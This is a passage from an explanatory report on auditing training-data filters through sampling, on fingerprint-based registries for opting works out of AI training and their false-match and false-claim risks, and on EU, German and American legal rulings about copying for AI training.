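For example, imagine a filter against dangerous biology that screens 100 million documents and removes 1 million. Of the removed documents, 300,000 are dangerous. Of the 99 million kept, 9,900 (one in 10,000) are dangerous. The filter's precision is 30% and its recall is 97%, but the auditor doesn't know either figure yet.

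An auditor can narrow precision to between about 27% and 33% by labelling 1,000 removed documents, but would learn almost nothing about recall from labelling 1,000 kept ones, because there is a 90% chance that none of them is dangerous. If a sample of n kept documents contains no dangerous ones, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that their share is below about 3/n. For a sample of 1,000, that limit is 0.3% of the kept documents, or 297,000, so recall could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

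| Kept documents labelled at random | Dangerous ones expected | Estimate of all misses if the auditor finds that many |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0 to 297,000 (none found) |
| 20,000 | 2 | 1,200 to 36,000 |
| 1 million | 100 | 8,000 to 12,000 |

A stratified sample, which takes more documents from groups where misses are likely, needs fewer labels. Suppose 9,000 of the 9,900 misses are among the 1 million kept documents that scored just below the threshold. Labelling 10,000 of these would find about 90 dangerous ones, giving an estimate of roughly 7,000 to 11,000 misses in this group.

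If the auditor labels 10,000 of the other 98 million documents and finds no misses, the 98 million could still contain up to 29,000. The filter's score helps to find harmful documents that it nearly caught, but not those it rated as clearly harmless, such as a method described in slang. An auditor could search for these with keywords, or have a language model read a million low-scoring documents and people check whatever it flags. If the language model wrongly flagged one harmless document in 1,000, people would have to read about 1,000 false alarms to find the nine or so real misses, and they would still overlook any that the language model missed.

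Developers may also need to take extra samples of rare kinds of removed documents. If only one removed document in 1,000 is in a minority dialect, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one, too few to reveal a bias like that of the C4 blocklist. Labellers should judge both whether a document belongs to the target category and whether the developer should have removed it. Otherwise they will miss over-blocking when the filter correctly identifies a biosafety manual that was worth keeping.

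An audit finds only a few of the wrongly removed documents, but it can show what they have in common. If many are reports on epidemics, the developer can change the rule and run the filter again, which could bring back thousands of reports that nobody complained about. Restoring them is possible only if the developer still has the removed documents or can download them again. EU law lets developers keep copies made for text and data mining only for as long as the mining requires, so it is safer to draw and label the audit sample before deleting anything.

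### Using fingerprints to refuse AI training

Fingerprints can also help owners keep their work out of training sets. The usual way to refuse is robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website that crawlers should not fetch. It covers only that website, so a photographer who blocks crawlers from her own site can't stop them from collecting her picture from a fan's blog. She can put a refusal in the picture's metadata, but websites often remove it. A fingerprint avoids both problems, because anyone with a copy of the picture can recompute the fingerprint and look it up in a registry of refusals.

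So far, such registries have mostly failed or remained small. In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool meant to recognise copyrighted text, sound, pictures and video and let owners choose whether OpenAI could train on them. OpenAI planned to have it ready by 2025 but did not release it that year. The company Spawning ran a Do Not Train registry, which no longer appeared to be maintained in January 2026, according to *Stakeholder’s consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026) by the European think tank Open Future. Open Future viewed the design of TDM.ai, a fingerprint-based system from the company Liccium, more favourably, but noted that nobody was actively using it yet.

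The European Commission has been trying to get owners and developers to agree on a list of opt-out methods. Its consultation covered seven, including Spawning's registry and TDM.ai. Bitkom, a German industry association, concluded in *Technical TDM Opt Out Solutions* that none was mature or widely used. Participants in a June 2026 workshop disagreed so much that the Commission delayed the next one, according to *Copyright & AI* (2026), an article from the technology industry's Disruptive Competition Project. The Commission intends to publish the agreed list and review it at least every two years (SCL, *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*).

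A study for the Commission found that an EU registry of opt-outs from AI training would be feasible, according to *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026). The study proposed testing a central search tool linked to industry or national bodies that register the works. The Commission plans a pilot with the EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO). Creative Commons, the organisation behind the free licences, also wants an EU registry (*Key Issues*, 2026). STM, which represents publishers, objects that a registry would be expensive and would not settle whether AI companies comply (*EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*).

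### How well would the ISCC work?

The study recommends the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an open standard that combines several codes for one file. According to Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, one code reflects descriptive metadata such as the title, one is a fingerprint of the content, one comes from the file's raw bytes, one is for similarity of meaning, and one is for checking that the file is unchanged. To refuse training, an owner computes the ISCC, creates a record in the registry and attaches the refusal. A developer who obtains a file computes its ISCC and checks it against the registry.

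The article's claim that such fingerprints can recognise a work despite compression, cropping and minor edits is too optimistic for cropped pictures. The standard's open-source software computes a picture's 64-bit content code in much the same way as pHash. In McKeown and Buchanan's tests, pHash could not catch most cropped copies without also matching some unrelated photographs.

The number of false matches would depend heavily on how many differing bits the developer accepts. If a developer compared 5 billion pictures with 10 million refusals, and each bit were an independent coin toss, accepting up to 4 differing bits would produce about 1,800 false matches, and accepting up to 8 would produce about 14 million. The real numbers would be higher, since MONET's developers found unrelated pictures only one bit apart.

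An owner can change a record at any time, and later checks will use the new record, but this won't change a model that has already been trained. The developer must also download a work before computing its fingerprint, so the registry can keep the work out of training but can't prevent it from being copied for the check. For that reason, the study describes a way for owners to exclude whole websites before any crawler visits them.

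### What would stop false ownership claims?

The opt-out registry would not "adjudicate ownership", according to the study covered in Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. Anyone with rights in a work could register it, by hand or in bulk. A careless company could therefore register opt-outs for thousands of works it doesn't own, much as a news channel once claimed NASA's footage through Content ID.

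One safeguard is to verify who makes each claim. CommonsDB, a pilot registry of public-domain and freely licensed works, requires a digital signature tied to a verified identity (McCarthy, 2026, *Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference*). Signatures make it possible to trace false claims and exclude people who keep making them, but they can't show that a claim is true. CommonsDB holds more than 6.6 million declarations, but the records came from five cultural organisations, including the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam, so the pilot provides little evidence of how an open registry would handle fraud.

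In *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, Keller and Posth (2026) propose many registries instead of one, each run by people who know the works and can check claims and correct errors. The EUIPO would certify the registries. (Posth works for Liccium, which sells registry technology.) A musicians' society could probably spot a false claim to a member's song sooner than a central office. Owners who belong to no such society would be most exposed to false claims.

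A registry could also compare every new refusal with existing records. If someone tried to register a museum's public-domain recording and it matched an entry in CommonsDB, the registry could send the claim to a human reviewer. It could also alert whoever first registered a work when someone else tries to register it. An alert would not help someone like Samantha Shokin, whose own recording a company claimed, unless she had registered before the company did. Requiring an expiry date, which YouTube does not do, would deal with refusals that outlast the copyright.

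False refusals would at first earn less than false Content ID claims, which can bring in advertising revenue, because the proposed registry would have no licensing marketplace. The Wolters Kluwer article suggests that the registry's records could one day support one, which would make fraud more profitable. Developers would have little reason to investigate a doubtful refusal, because dropping one picture out of billions would hardly affect their training data, while ignoring a valid refusal could lead to a lawsuit. Most false refusals would therefore probably remain in place.

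### What a match means under European law

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy "lawfully accessible works" for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved that right. For works on the public web, the reservation should be machine-readable. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) states that if the reservation is valid, an AI developer needs the owner's permission.

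The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on how this applies to AI training. In the Like Company case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, concluded in November 2026 that the exception generally covers the training of language models. His view does not bind the judges, and they may not reach the question because he considers it hypothetical in this case. He also warns in the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional.

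If the judges agree with Szpunar, a match will show that a developer copied a work, but not that the copying was unlawful. Someone would still have to find out whether the work was lawfully accessible and whether a valid refusal existed at the time. The fingerprint contains neither fact, so developers need to record where and when they obtained each file. Szpunar also stresses that the special right of press publishers protects an article's wording, not the facts in it. Failing to match a news report retold in entirely new words may therefore have no legal importance.

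Under the EU's AI Act, every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must have a policy for respecting such refusals. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the Act's voluntary code of practice promise that their web crawlers, and those that others run for them, will obey robots.txt and any other opt-out methods the Commission later lists. They also promise to give copyright owners a contact point for complaints. For collections that someone else had already assembled, the code leaves the ordinary copyright rules in force, so a developer that finds a match in one can't assume that every refusal was respected.

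The Act also requires a public summary of the training data. It must list the large public data sets used, the names of the crawlers, when they ran and the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The summary can show a newspaper that a developer crawled its site, but not whether a particular article passed the filters. A photographer with a small website may not find it listed, and if her picture came from a large image host, she would see only the host's name. The Commission recommends that developers answer owners' questions about particular domains, but this is voluntary.

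### German and American rulings

German courts have applied the EU exception. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures to compare it with its caption. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court ruled for LAION. The website that hosted the picture had prohibited automated use in ordinary English, but Kneschke had not shown that software could reliably read such a refusal in 2021, when LAION made the copy. When a filter matches a work with a written refusal, whether the copy was lawful may therefore depend on the year it was downloaded.

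A month earlier, a Munich court had ruled against OpenAI in a case about nine German songs. ChatGPT could reproduce much of the lyrics in answer to simple prompts. The court held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics and that the mining exception did not cover those copies. OpenAI could still appeal. Under this reasoning, a match in the training data is only part of the evidence. The developer also has to test whether the model can recite the text, which is most likely when the data contains many copies of it.

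The United States has no comparable opt-out rule, so American courts consider whether training is fair use. In February 2025, federal judge Stephanos Bibas in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used the legal publisher Thomson Reuters' case summaries to build a competing research tool. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria in California ruled for Meta because the writers who sued it had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be unlawful in many other cases. A match alone would not have decided either case, because both rulings depended largely on market effects.

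Another Californian judge, William Alsup, considered where the copies came from. He ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, and that the company could lawfully scan printed books it had bought. But he held that downloading millions of pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not fair use. A scanned book and a pirated copy of it can have the same text fingerprint, so telling them apart requires the developer's records.

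Anthropic agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Authors usually can't find out whether a developer has copied their work, but in this case they could search a list of the titles. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not to retrain its models.
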